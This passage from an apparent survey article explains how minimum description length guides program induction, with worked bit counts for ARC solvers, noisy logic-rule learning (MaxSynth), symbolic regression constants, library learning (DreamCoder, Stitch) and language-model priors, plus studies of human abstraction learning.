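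The rehearsal factor removes most of the protection against such accidents. An unexplained colour takes about 10 bits over three examples, so an ordinary two-part code accepts an expression for it only if the expression is shorter than that. With a factor of 100, the limit is about 1,000 bits, far more than a short expression needs. Ferré suggests changing both this factor and the code lengths of expressions.

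The criterion may not explain all 21 failures, however. The 2025 version stops at the first model that predicts every example, so it doesn't test whether a simpler model would fit as well. If one exists, description length would have given it a better score, and the failure is due to the search. The criterion is at fault only when the contrived model actually has the better score.

### When the search misses a model

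Another 62 training tasks seemed solvable with the existing patterns and functions, but MADIL found no solution. In 21 of these, reaching the solution requires a step that doesn't shorten the description, although the finished model would. The greedy search rejects such a step on its own. MADIL can combine it with the next step, but this doesn't help when shortening the description takes more than two steps. Ferré proposes letting the search accept some steps that make the description longer.

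He suspects that some of these detours exist only because the code lengths are badly designed. Connected shapes, for instance, are a small fraction of all possible arrangements of cells, so they should take fewer bits than scattered cells. MADIL's code makes too little use of this, so a refinement that divides a grid into objects can look less useful than it is. With better code lengths, the greedy search would accept some of these steps.

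In 15 tasks, the problem was that the descriptions MADIL keeps vary too little. MADIL parses each grid separately, so it may choose one background colour or way of separating objects in the first example and another in the second. A refinement has to work in every example, so MADIL discards it if the description it needs is missing from the best three for even one example. Parsing all the inputs together would let MADIL make such choices once for the whole task. Parsing inputs together with outputs would also reveal what stays the same and what changes.

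### When the language has no model

If the 62 tasks include all those that the existing language could have solved, then the language could not express solutions to roughly 190 of the 400 training tasks. No criterion or amount of searching can help with these. MADIL has no good way to describe spirals and staircases, which are easiest to understand as drawing instructions. It handles overlapping objects poorly and cannot express that one object is next to another. It also cannot build an output by stacking pieces, a method that worked well for Icecuber.

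Conditionals and recursion are also missing, and some tasks need them. The approach can accommodate conditionals, since the spreadsheet version had them, but they made the search harder. One of the 14 tasks failed because the program introduced an alternative too early.

Conditionals would cause another problem on grids, because they allow lookup tables. An ordinary two-part code rejects these. But when each example counts a hundred times, encoding an output in the data takes about a hundred times as many bits as encoding it in the model, so a lookup table would beat any model that leaves the outputs unexplained. Since the search stops at the first model that fits, it might never reach the real rule.

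## How does the principle handle noisy or one-sided examples?

A search that requires a perfect fit will reject the intended program if one example contains a typing error. Suppose a user of the toy language enters ten pairs that follow x + 3 but mistypes one output. The program x + 3 no longer fits all ten pairs, and almost certainly no other short program does. A two-part code can still use x + 3, because the second part of the message can correct the program's output where it differs from the example.

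After the program, the sender can state how many outputs are exceptions (in the shifted Elias gamma code), which ones they are, and their recorded values. For ten pairs, the table takes 161 bits, and x + 3 takes 95 before any exceptions. One exception adds 3 bits for the count, log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 for the position and 8 for the output. The total is 109.3 bits, still about 52 fewer than the table.

x + 3 gives the shorter message with up to six wrong outputs out of ten. Six exceptions bring the total to 155.7 bits, and a seventh brings it to 164.9. Four correct outputs are enough because each output has 256 possible values, so a program unrelated to the data would hardly ever get four right.

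The sums change when outputs are only true or false. An exception then needs no correction beyond its position, since the right answer is the opposite of the predicted one, but a useless rule is also right half the time. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the best code spends −log₂(1 − ε) bits on each label that agrees with the rule and −log₂ ε on each that does not. An error therefore adds

$$\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

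bits. That is 6.6 bits if 1 per cent of labels are wrong, 3.2 bits at 10 per cent, 1.2 at 30 per cent and nothing at 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information. So no single charge per error is right for all data. Handa (2021), in *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, makes the same point for programs in general. The chance of recovering the hidden program depends on how well the penalty for errors matches the process that corrupted the data, and Handa shows how to derive the best penalty from even imperfect knowledge of that process.

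### Logical rules with exceptions

Much of the work on noisy examples comes from inductive logic programming (ILP), which is program induction with logical rules. The learner receives background facts about some objects, positive examples for which a statement is true, and negative examples for which it is false. It looks for rules that cover the positive examples but not the negative ones. Rules cover an example if, together with the facts, they imply that the statement is true of it. Wahlig (2021), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, illustrates this with a classic puzzle about five eastbound and five westbound trains. One solution is that a train is eastbound if it has a short, two-wheeled car with a closed roof. Written in logic, this rule has five literals, or basic statements: the conclusion that train A is eastbound, and the conditions that A has a car B, that B is short,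 that B has two wheels and that B's roof is closed.

In 1992 Stephen Muggleton, Ashwin Srinivasan and Michael Bain measured how far rules compress examples, using a Turing-machine-based encoding that reflects the complexity of proofs. Darrell Conklin and Ian Witten argued in 1994 that the best rules are those that let a sender communicate the examples in the fewest bits. Ross Quinlan's Foil (1990) and Muggleton's Progol (1995) were working systems that used scores of this kind, but they chose one rule at a time, so the finished set of rules was not guaranteed to have the best total score.

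Later systems could learn recursive rules and guarantee the smallest program, but many required a perfect fit to the examples. Popper, for example, returns the smallest program that covers every positive example and no negative one. Wahlig points out that such a program is bound to overfit when examples are mislabelled. Wahlig's version of Popper tolerated errors but ran more slowly.

Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, extended Popper into a system called MaxSynth, which minimises

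$$\text{literals} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}$$

A false positive is a negative example that the rules cover, and a false negative is a positive example that they miss. The empty program has no literals and misses every positive example, so its cost in MaxSynth is the number of positive examples. To beat it, a rule must cover more positive examples than it has literals and false positives together. On the ten trains, the textbook five-literal rule makes no errors and has a cost of 5, the same as the empty program. A sixth eastbound train that the rule covers would break the tie in the rule's favor.

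MaxSynth generates small programs in order of size and tests each one on the examples. It keeps those that cover at least one positive example, even if they also cover negative ones, and uses a MaxSAT solver to find the best combination. A MaxSAT solver satisfies every required condition while breaking optional ones with the smallest total weight. Here the weights are the sizes of the chosen programs and 1 for every error, so the solver minimizes program size plus errors. MaxSynth also uses this total to skip many programs. If a rule covers eight positive examples, a stricter version covers at most eight, so a version with nine literals would add more to the total than it could remove. In one task, this kind of reasoning reduced the number of programs to test from 21,025 to 136. Hocquette and colleagues prove that the search, if it runs to the end, always returns a program with the smallest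 total.

They compared MaxSynth with Popper and with Aleph, an older system that tolerates noise but chooses one rule at a time. In most tasks they added the noise themselves by flipping a share of the training labels. The accuracies on new examples, in per cent, include these:

| Task | Flipped labels | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | none | 100 | 100 | 50 |
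| Reversing a list | 20% | 100 | 52 | 50 |
| Zendo (a rule-guessing game), second rule | 20% | 100 | 58 | 60 |
| Toxicity of Alzheimer's drugs | unknown | 74 | 64 | 83 |
| "Minimal decay" (a simple game) | none | 75 | 100 | 100 |

MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of 42 tasks and significantly less accurate on 4. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, it still scored over 90 per cent on the rules of rock-paper-scissors, while Popper and Aleph scored under 55 per cent. The comparison with Popper mostly confirms that a system must tolerate noise to learn from noisy data. Aleph is the stronger competitor, but it ran with its default score, which counts errors and ignores rule size, and Hocquette and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have improved its results.

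### One unit per literal, one unit per error

The sum of literals and errors only approximates a code length, with the number of literals standing in for L(M) and the number of errors for the bits needed to list the exceptions. In a real message, a literal needs enough bits to pick its predicate (the property or relation it mentions) from those available and to say which variables it applies to. With 64 predicates, picking the predicate alone takes 6 bits. Naming one exception among 1,000 examples takes about 10 bits. A literal and an error therefore take a similar number of bits, so weighting them equally is a reasonable guess, but the right weighting depends on the vocabulary, the number of examples and the amount of noise. Hocquette and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to measure the second part of the message in logic.

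The minimal decay game shows what can happen when errors have the wrong weight relative to literals. The labels were all correct, and Popper found an 11-literal program that classified every test example correctly. MaxSynth instead chose a 5-literal program that misclassified two positive training examples, for a total description length of 7. The longer program would have won if each error had counted as more than three literals. Errors should have been weighted very heavily, but MaxSynth had no way to determine that the data was noiseless. A two-part code that allows exceptions can always encode perfect data as a simpler rule plus a few errors.

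*An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) is a larger test of whether the criterion helps when the search is not the obstacle. It reports runs of one system to completion with seven cost functions on 25 domains. On the noisy domains, MaxSynth's cost function beat the four that put one type of error strictly before the other, but it did not beat one that simply counts errors. It did better than error counting on five noisy domains, including the Alzheimer's drugs and three sets of chemicals that may cause cancer, and worse on four.

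One of those four is a database about a university department. The best rule there has 5 literals and covers 5 positive training examples and 2 negative ones. MaxSynth rejects it because the literals and negative examples add 7 to the total it minimizes, while the positive examples subtract only 5, although the rule predicts better than the empty program. Each task also restricts the form of the rules, which probably prevents much of the overfitting that could result from counting errors alone, without a penalty on length.

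### When every example is positive

People often have only positive examples. A user teaching a computer what a valid date looks like can easily supply valid dates but may not think to supply invalid ones. MaxSynth's cost function fails completely in this case because it favors the rule "everything is true", however many examples there are. That rule has a conclusion and no conditions, so it has one literal, and it makes no errors when every example is positive. Its cost is therefore 1, while any rule with a condition has a cost of at least 2.

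This is because the description length counts only the bits for the labels and treats the labeled objects as known, so the encoding is conditional. Sharma and colleagues also count the bits for the objects. Those bits don't cancel in a comparison of rules, because in their code the rule helps describe which objects occur.

Their 17.5-bit message about prime digits shows how this works. The background facts state which digits are prime, even and odd. The label is true for 2 and 5 and false for 3, and the rule under test is that it is true for primes. The rule comes with two probabilities: 0.88 that a digit it covers is really positive, and 0.86 that a digit it doesn't cover is really negative. No example falls outside the rule, so the second figure comes from the prior alone. The message has these parts, in bits, with the rule "everything is true" worked out by the same formulas for comparison:

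| Part of the message | Primes | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of conditions and variables | 0 | 0 |
| Naming the predicate | 2.0 | 0 |
| The two probabilities | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| How many examples the rule covers | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| **Hypothesis** | **12.1** | **10.1** |
| Which digits occur | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Their labels | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| **Examples** | **5.4** | **10.3** |
| **Total** | **17.5** | **20.4** |

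The arrangement takes no bits because a single condition can be arranged in only one way. Three conditions could be arranged in three ways, as one, two or three rules, which would take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Naming "prime" takes 2 bits because it appears in 4 of the 16 background facts. (Sharma and colleagues list only 14 facts, which would make it 1.8 bits.) A predicate that appears in more facts has a shorter codeword, so the code favours general rules.

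The receiver also needs to know how many of the three examples the rule covers, because the two probabilities apply to different groups. The code assigns each example a probability of 0.1 of being on the wrong side of the rule. If the rule covers all three, both positives are on the right side and the negative is on the wrong side. This has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, so it takes 3.6 bits to encode.

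The labels take 3.4 bits because the rule is right twice and wrong once, which has probability 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.093. These 3.4 bits are the penalty for the exception, calculated from the error rate included in the rule instead of fixed at 1.

The two rules differ most in the number of bits needed to specify which digits occur. Three of the 4 prime digits can be chosen in 4 ways, so specifying the choice takes 2 bits, while three of all ten digits can be chosen in 120 ways, which takes 6.9 bits. "Everything is true" uses 2 fewer bits because it doesn't name a predicate, but it needs 4.9 more to describe the examples.

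Suppose the examples are 2, 3, 5 and 7, all positive. Under "everything is true", choosing four digits out of ten takes log₂ 210 ≈ 7.7 bits. Under the prime rule, the choice takes no bits because there are only four primes to choose from. In general, if a rule covers a fraction q of the possible objects, it saves at least log₂(1/q) bits on each positive example inside it, compared with "everything is true". A rule that covers 1 per cent of the objects saves at least 6.6 bits per example, which soon makes up for the bits needed to state a few conditions.

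The same argument works in reverse for negative examples. If the only examples are the six non-prime digits, all negative, MaxSynth gives the empty program a score of zero, and no rule can score lower. In the code of Sharma and colleagues, the prime rule excludes exactly six digits, so it again saves the 7.7 bits needed to choose six digits out of ten.

All this assumes that the examples are random draws from the objects on each side of the rule. If they aren't, the chosen rule may be too narrow, like the toy model's limit of 32. A rule that covers only the examples already seen needs no bits to specify which objects occur, so only its own length counts against it.

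### A test of the two scores

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the longer calculation leads to better rules. In most experiments they generated 10,000 random programs for each task and used each score to choose one from the same list, so the search could not explain any difference in results. The 30 standard tasks included train puzzles, Zendo and a one-dimensional version of ARC. Accuracy was averaged equally over positive and negative test examples, so a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent.

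The two scores showed no significant difference on the standard tasks, when the researchers added between 10 and 50 per cent noise, or on the real Alzheimer's data. The researchers suspect that their prior assumed too little noise. Its settings support this, since its expected error rate for noisy tasks was about one in 5,000 examples.

The gains came from small or lopsided sets of examples. With a single training example, choosing programs by Sharma and colleagues' score was on average 6.8 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by MaxSynth's cost. The score's preference for general predicates could account for nearly all of this gain, since replacing it with equal codeword lengths lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. With more than one example, that preference made no significant difference.

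For one-sided examples, a search by a constraint solver replaced the random list. The solver needs costs that add up in a simple way, so straight segments approximated the curved parts of the formula. The gain was 9.2 points with only positive examples and 25.9 points with only negative ones. The largest gain on a single task was 50 points, the difference between guessing and a perfect score, and the largest loss was 4.8. On ordinary noiseless tasks, the solver-based version did no better than MaxSynth's cost.

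So the simple cost seems good enough when both kinds of example are plentiful, and counting the bits for the objects matters when one kind is missing. But the method needs a finite list of possible objects and a user-set prior on errors, and its search, unlike MaxSynth's, can't guarantee the best program.

### How precisely to state a constant

Scientific measurements are noisy in a different way, because every output is slightly off and none is simply wrong. Symbolic regression is program induction for such data. It looks for a formula, such as y = ax² + b, and for the values of its constants. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a point that misses the formula's prediction by r adds

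$$\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

nats to the message. A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits. A miss of one standard deviation takes 0.7 bits and a miss of three takes 6.5. Writing down the measurements to a fixed number of digits takes further bits, but these are the same for every formula.

The constants create a new problem, because a real number has infinitely many digits and the sender must decide where to stop. Too few digits make the formula fit badly, and too many make the model needlessly long. Reuter and de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, set out the calculation that finds the best compromise. Round the constant to the nearest point on a grid of width Δ. Halving Δ adds one bit to the constant. The loss of fit depends on the Fisher information I, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as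 the constant moves away from its best value. On average, rounding adds IΔ²/24 nats to the data. The part of the message that depends on Δ is therefore

$$\frac{I\Delta^2}{24} - \ln \Delta$$

which is smallest when

$$\Delta = \sqrt{12/I}$$

Since the standard error of the constant is 1/√I, the best grid is about 3.5 standard errors wide, which is surprisingly coarse. If the constant is the average of 12 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, the information is 12 and the grid width is 1, so the sender should round to the nearest whole number. Four times as much data halves the width and justifies one more bit, so with 48 measurements the width is 0.5. With 1,200 measurements it is 0.1.

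This agrees with a simpler rule that Hitoshi Iba and colleagues used in 1994, when they brought description length into genetic programming, a search that creates new formulas by mutating and recombining existing ones. For each constant in a formula, they added ½ log N to its description length, where N is the number of data points. This term also grows by one bit when N increases fourfold. With it, their formulas stayed smaller and became more accurate.

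### Trying every formula

Genetic programming can miss the best formula, and its users often choose by eye among several candidates that trade accuracy against size. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, address both problems. They list every formula that a given set of operators can express up to a maximum size, fit the constants of each, and rank the formulas by the length

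$$-\ln P(D \mid \hat\theta) + k\ln n + \sum_j \ln c_j + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\ln|\hat\theta_i| + \tfrac12\ln I_i - \tfrac12\ln 3\right)$$

The first term is the length of the data when the constants have their best values. The second covers the structure of a formula with k symbols of n different kinds. The third covers whole numbers in the formula, such as exponents. The last term is the length of the d fitted constants, including their signs, after each is rounded to its best grid.

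As an example, take the choice between a flat line y = b and a sloping line y = ax + b. The flat line has one symbol, so its structure takes nothing. The sloping line has five symbols (plus, times, a, x and b) of four kinds, if both constants count as the same kind, and 5 log₂ 4 makes 10 bits. Suppose the best slope is t standard errors from zero. Stating it takes log₂(t/3.46) + 1 bits, and including it shortens the data by t²/2 nats. With t = 4, the slope adds 11.2 bits and saves 11.5. The sloping line therefore needs a slope about four standard errors from zero, whereas the usual 5 per cent significance test requires about two. (This assumes that the noise level is known and that the x-values average zero, so that b is the same in both formulas.)

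The formula for the length slightly underestimates the nats needed to encode constants, for two reasons. It allots only ln m nats to a whole number m, which leaves none to mark where the number ends. No prefix code has these lengths, because the shares of codewords they imply, 1/m for each m, add up to infinity. The formula as Reuter and de Franca give it also leaves out the average rounding loss, which is half a nat per constant at the best grid width.

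Bartlett and colleagues applied the method to measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Out of 5.2 million formulas, about 40 had a shorter description than the Friedmann equation, which cosmologists derive from general relativity. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, reports that the method also found formulas that beat MOND, a proposed change to the law of gravity in galaxies, and others that beat several standard models of inflation, the rapid expansion that may have occurred just after the Big Bang.

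These results mean that the data don't single out the accepted formula, but they are weaker evidence that the formula is wrong. The code counts only symbols and digits, so the Friedmann equation's codeword is no shorter for following from a theory that many other observations support. A physicist who took that support into account would give the equation a much shorter codeword.

When the true formula is known, the ranking does reasonably well. Reuter and de Franca report that the right formula isn't always first but is among the top choices, and they recommend treating the list as candidates to investigate. Some of the competing formulas are ones no scientist would write, such as x to the power x. In 2023 Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira replaced the count of symbols with probabilities learned from a collection of established equations, which moved accurate but odd formulas further down the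 list. This change could also make an unfamiliar but correct formula harder to find.

Recent work has moved towards keeping many formulas and averaging over their constants. In April 2026 Geoffrey Bomarito and Patrick Leser published a method that draws formulas in proportion to their posterior probability. It has no penalty on a formula's structure and penalises complexity only by averaging the fit over the possible values of each constant, so a formula with many constants loses probability if most of their values fit badly. On noisy data, the method had lower errors than genetic programming on both training and test points. Results from two related systems, published in 2025 and 2026, are less secure. Reuter and de Franca tried to reproduce them, found that the published code didn't match the papers, and could not recover the true formulas even after correcting it.

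Most of these methods treat the inputs as exact, but a telescope or thermometer can introduce errors in x as easily as in y. In 2023, Bartlett and Desmond treated the true inputs as unknown values drawn from a bell curve and averaged over them. The message then has to jointly encode the observed inputs and outputs. In the survey's only application of this approach to symbolic regression, on astrophysical data, the calculation slowed the search.

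## How does the choice of programming language affect the result?

When examples are few, the choice of programming language can decide which program wins. In the toy language, the shortest message for the single pair (3, 6) encoded x + x, although the true program was x + 3. Now add a fifth symbol, "plus3", which takes one argument and adds 3 to it. With five equally likely symbols, each takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits instead of 2, and the Kraft sum is still exactly 1. The program "plus3 x" has two symbols and takes 4.64 bits, while "+ x x" has three and takes 6.97. With the flag bit and the 8 bits for the input, the messages have these lengths:

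| Message after (3, 6) | Four symbols | Five symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 17 | 17 |
| x + x | 15 | 15.97 |
| x + 3 | 23 | 13.64 |

On the same evidence, x + x was 256 times as probable as x + 3 in the old language, but x + 3 is five times as probable as x + x in the new one. If the user had wanted doubling, the new symbol would have led to the wrong answer.

A second pair, (10, 13), rules out doubling in either language. With the new symbol, x + 3 also gives a shorter encoding than the table after one pair instead of two.

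Programs that don't use plus3 get longer, by 0.32 bits per symbol. For example, x(x + 4) + 7 goes from 30 bits to 32.3, while x(x + 3) + 7 drops from 30 to 21.9. Adding a symbol is therefore a bet on which tasks will come up. (The invariance theorem limits the difference between two languages to a constant only if both are universal. The four-symbol language has no way to define plus3 once and refer back to it, so the difference grows with every use.)

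### When a new function pays for itself

Designers usually place this bet by hand, which leaves the rule open to a charge of arbitrariness. A learner that has already solved many tasks can instead choose new functions by description length. These functions form a library, and the learner looks for the library that minimises

$$L(\text{library}) + \sum_t L(p_t \mid \text{library})$$

where p_t is the solution to task t, rewritten with the library's functions. This is a two-part code in which the data are programs.

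In the toy language, defining plus3 as "+ x 3" takes 14 bits. Each task whose solution is x + 3 then takes 4.64 bits instead of 14, which saves 9.36. With two such tasks, the definition reduces the total length by 4.7 bits, assuming the learner has no other programs. If its other solutions contain 100 symbols and never add 3, the definition lengthens them by 32.2 bits in total, and it takes five x + 3 tasks to reduce the total length. With 1,000 such symbols, it takes 36 tasks.

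A function also has to capture the right amount of structure. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three small programs that contain, in ordinary notation, the expressions 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x) and 3 + x × (2 + 1). All three expressions have the form 3 + a × b. If each symbol counts as one unit and the placeholders a and b count as nothing, a function for 3 + a × b takes three units to define. It replaces three symbols with one in three places, so it saves 6 − 3 = 3 units overall. The more general function 3 + a, which is plus3 again, takes two units to define and fits in four places, but it captures less structure and saves only one unit in each, so it saves 4 − 2 = 2 units overall.

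### DreamCoder and Stitch

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known system of this kind. It cycles through three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks and keeps up to five for each task. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites these programs to expose what they have in common, and adds functions to the library as long as they shorten the total description length. In the dreaming phase, it trains a neural network on old tasks and on random programs written with the current library, so that the network can predict from a task's examples which functions the solution will need.

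The network is there because a library lets solutions use fewer function calls but gives each call more functions to choose from. The search work grows roughly as the number of choices raised to the power of the number of calls. The 0.32 bits that plus3 added to every other symbol are a small example of the effect of having more choices.

Programs often share structure that becomes visible only when they are rewritten. In one of the paper's examples, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number, both written with bare recursion. Their shared structure is map, a function that applies an operation to every item of a list. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the two programs within the system's limits. The system stores them all in a graph of about a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute.

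Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of 108 text-editing problems within 10 minutes each. After training on 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6 per cent. With an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3 per cent. The best program in a 2017 competition solved 82.4 per cent, using a library that people had written for each problem. DreamCoder also learned to sort lists with five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language, and brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it there. The system also learned 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples, after first building functions for vector algebra.

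Ellis and colleagues also tested versions that stored whole solutions in the library without looking for common parts. The full system solved more new tasks than these versions in every domain, which is good evidence that compression helped.

Most later work replaced the computationally intensive rewriting step. Bowers and colleagues' tool, Stitch, starts with an empty pattern and fills it in one piece at a time. A more detailed pattern can fit only where the vaguer one did, so the combined size of those places sets an upper limit on what any completed version could save. Stitch drops the pattern if it has already found a function that saves more than this limit. It found libraries about as good as DreamCoder's, 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and with about a hundredth of the memory.

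Stitch gains this speed by comparing programs symbol by symbol. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) notes that Stitch guarantees the best function by its own measure but doesn't support equations between programs, so it treats x + 3 and 3 + x as different. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* that even without such equations, finding the single most useful function is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every input. Their proof covers programs that are just flat lists of symbols.

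### Libraries that nobody uses

Later systems added language models to the cycle. LILO (2024) uses a language model to write programs and Stitch to compress them, then generates documentation for the new functions. *DreamProver* (2026) applies the wake-sleep cycle to mathematical proofs, with a library of lemmas that a language model generalises from the intermediate steps of earlier proofs. *VeriBase* (2026) builds libraries of theorems about how pieces of software behave.

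A system that builds such a library can score better for other reasons. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems for mathematics that had reported higher accuracy, and found that they almost never reused a stored function. The gains seemed to come mainly from the language model correcting its own errors and from comparing several of its answers. In a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the same researchers found no direct reuse of lemmas and called for comparisons in which the system without a library gets the same amount of computation. By the same arithmetic as for plus3, storing a function that no later program uses only adds bits to the total description.

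### A language model's probability as a code length

A library of a few dozen functions covers a narrow domain, and people write programs about everything. A language model trained on text and code offers a much broader prior. It gives a probability to each token (a word or part of one) in view of the tokens before it. The code length of a program p with tokens p₁ to pₙ is therefore

$$L(p) = -\log_2 P(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P(p_i \mid p_1, \dots, p_{i-1})$$

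where the last token marks the end of the program. The probabilities of all finite texts sum to at most 1, so these lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality.

Under this encoding, a long program written in a familiar style can have a shorter description than a short, clever one. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each take 4.6 bits in total, while six tokens with a probability of 0.1 each take 19.9 bits. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, want this property because the program with the fewest characters is often unreadable. Their example is Perl golf, a game in which people write the shortest Perl program they can for a task.

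Librarian applies the library objective to ordinary Python. One language model proposes eight ways to rewrite three related programs using shared functions. A smaller model then measures the description length of each proposal, and the system keeps the shortest one that passes at least as many tests as the original. On collections of 30 programming contest solutions, the total description length fell by 47 per cent and the number of tokens by 34 per cent. The share of tests passed rose by 6.3 percentage points to 90.7 per cent.

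About 38 per cent of the new functions were used only once. In the toy code, such a function could never save as much length as its definition added. Under a language model, the program may still have a shorter description if splitting it into well-named functions makes its text more predictable. Kovačič and colleagues acknowledge that compression may not correspond to reuse. But they found that adding their selection step to an earlier system improved its results on new problems, from 49.3 to 69.9 per cent in simple drawing and from 90.2 to 94.7 per cent in handling dates.

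A language model can also propose programs, which avoids a search that grows exponentially with description length. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes candidate programs, each is tested on held-out examples, and the best is kept. For rules such as testing whether a number is prime, the method often recovered the exact program from a small set of examples. The prior then affects the result mainly through which programs are proposed, since the model will rarely propose a program to which it assigns very low probability.

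### Asking the user for the right example

Chan and Cotterell use a language model's probabilities to decide which example to ask for next. Their method starts with one or ten examples and has the model write 64 candidate programs in Python. It runs these on 64 test inputs and groups the programs that give identical outputs, so that different ways of writing the same function count together. It then picks the input whose output it expects to be most informative about which group is right, and asks the user for that output. It discards candidates that get the answer wrong and has the model write new ones when too few remain. The method stops once one group holds more than half of the total weight.

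In the toy example, asking about the input 3 again would be pointless because x + x, x + 3 and the constant 6 all give 6, while for any other input the three programs give different outputs.

Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. If the right group starts with a share w of the weight, no more than one half, and every answer supplies at least γ bits, the exact version of the method asks at most

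$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2w} \right\rfloor + 1$$

questions. For a group with a share of 1/1000 and answers worth at least one bit each, that is nine. The shorter the description of the right program, the fewer questions it takes to reach it.

They tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions with their names hidden. In these tests a computer that knows the function plays the part of the user, and the limit is 30 examples. The comparison is with an agent that uses the same language model but leaves it to choose the inputs and decide when to stop. With ten starting examples, the percentages of correct programs were:

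| Language model | Agent | Chan and Cotterell's method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4 | 22.6 |

The method's largest gain was 22 percentage points, with Olmo. With Qwen 2.5 7B and a single starting example, the method needed 10.5 fewer examples than the agent. Ministral did worse with the method than without it. All six models are small and date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

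Accuracy differed by at most 6 points among the four ways of choosing which input to ask about, though choosing at random took about one more example per run. A version that asked no questions was significantly less accurate for five of the six models. It wrote 112 programs and returned one from the largest group that fitted the starting example.

The main obstacle is the prior. A prior is well calibrated if, for example, groups of programs given 80 per cent of the weight are right 80 per cent of the time. For all six models, the heaviest group was right far less often than its weight implied. With one starting example, 34 to 63 per cent of runs settled on a wrong program, depending on the model. In another 13 to 49 per cent, the language model never wrote a program that fitted all the answers. Runs that returned a program used, on average, fewer than three of the 30 examples allowed.

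The toy learner would have made the same mistake. After the pair (3, 6), x + x held 76 per cent of the weight in the four-symbol language, so the method would have returned it without asking any questions. Chan and Cotterell prove that the exact method goes wrong only if some wrong group starts with more weight than the right one and fits every answer. A stricter stopping rule would presumably catch some of these cases but require more questions.

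When these probabilities are read as code lengths, the code depends on the starting examples, because the prompt contains them. A short description that fits those examples is therefore weaker evidence than usual. The answers to later questions don't have this problem, because the prior stays the same once the questions begin.

### Reuse and order in human learning

People also build libraries, but they may choose what goes into them differently from DreamCoder and Stitch, which look for functions that shorten programs they already have. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from a few shapes and operations. Participants could save any intermediate result as a helper for later patterns.

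Half of the participants saw a sequence in which each pattern extended an earlier one. On that sequence, both the participants and a DreamCoder-style learner chose helpers nearly as good as the best ones in hindsight. The other half saw patterns in groups of four that shared a hidden part. After the first pattern of a group, that part has occurred only once, so a score based on past solutions gives it no advantage over larger pieces of the same pattern. On this sequence, the participants' helpers shortened the description of the whole sequence, including patterns still to come, more than the learner's did.

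Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers with future tasks in mind. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human library contains the helpers most popular among all 30 participants, and a typical individual's library may be worse. The researchers also didn't build a learner that predicts future tasks, so they haven't shown that people choose helpers by making such predictions.

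Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, used melodies to study reuse. For each of five melodies, 96 participants learned five segments note by note, recalled each from memory, and then guessed how the melody would continue. In the researchers' model, a person stores a melody as a short program, such as "go up three steps from D" for the notes D, E, F, G. The length of a program is minus the logarithm of its probability given two libraries, one for the current melody and one that carries over between melodies. A program already in a library takes fewer bits and is easier to find.

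People's mistakes mostly simplified the melody. Simplifications that a shorter program could describe were more than five times as frequent as the next most common kind of error, repeating earlier notes. People also recalled a segment less accurately when its program was longer under the model's current libraries, and they slowed down where the model switched between subprograms. The model with two libraries was the best fit for 53 of the 96 participants, a version with one library for 21, a fixed grammar with no library for 17, and models of plain repetition or memorised chunks for the other five. Even the best model's predictions of who would do badly at continuing a melody had a correlation of only 0.23 with the real error rates.

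If learners reuse what they have stored, the order of their experience should matter. Suppose one learner has solved many tasks with x + 3 and added "plus3" to the four-symbol language, while another has solved many doubling tasks and added "double". Given the pair (3, 6), the first infers x + 3 and the second infers 2x, each with a program of 4.64 bits. A learner with both functions has six symbols, and the two programs tie at 5.17 bits. Zhou and colleagues also predict that what people learn early determines which later patterns are easy for them to learn. Their experiment offers only indirect support. Participants whose melodies had more in common with one another seemed to rely more on the library that carries over between melodies. The experiment did not vary the order in which people met the same material, which the researchers leave to future work.

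## Can neural networks find short descriptions?

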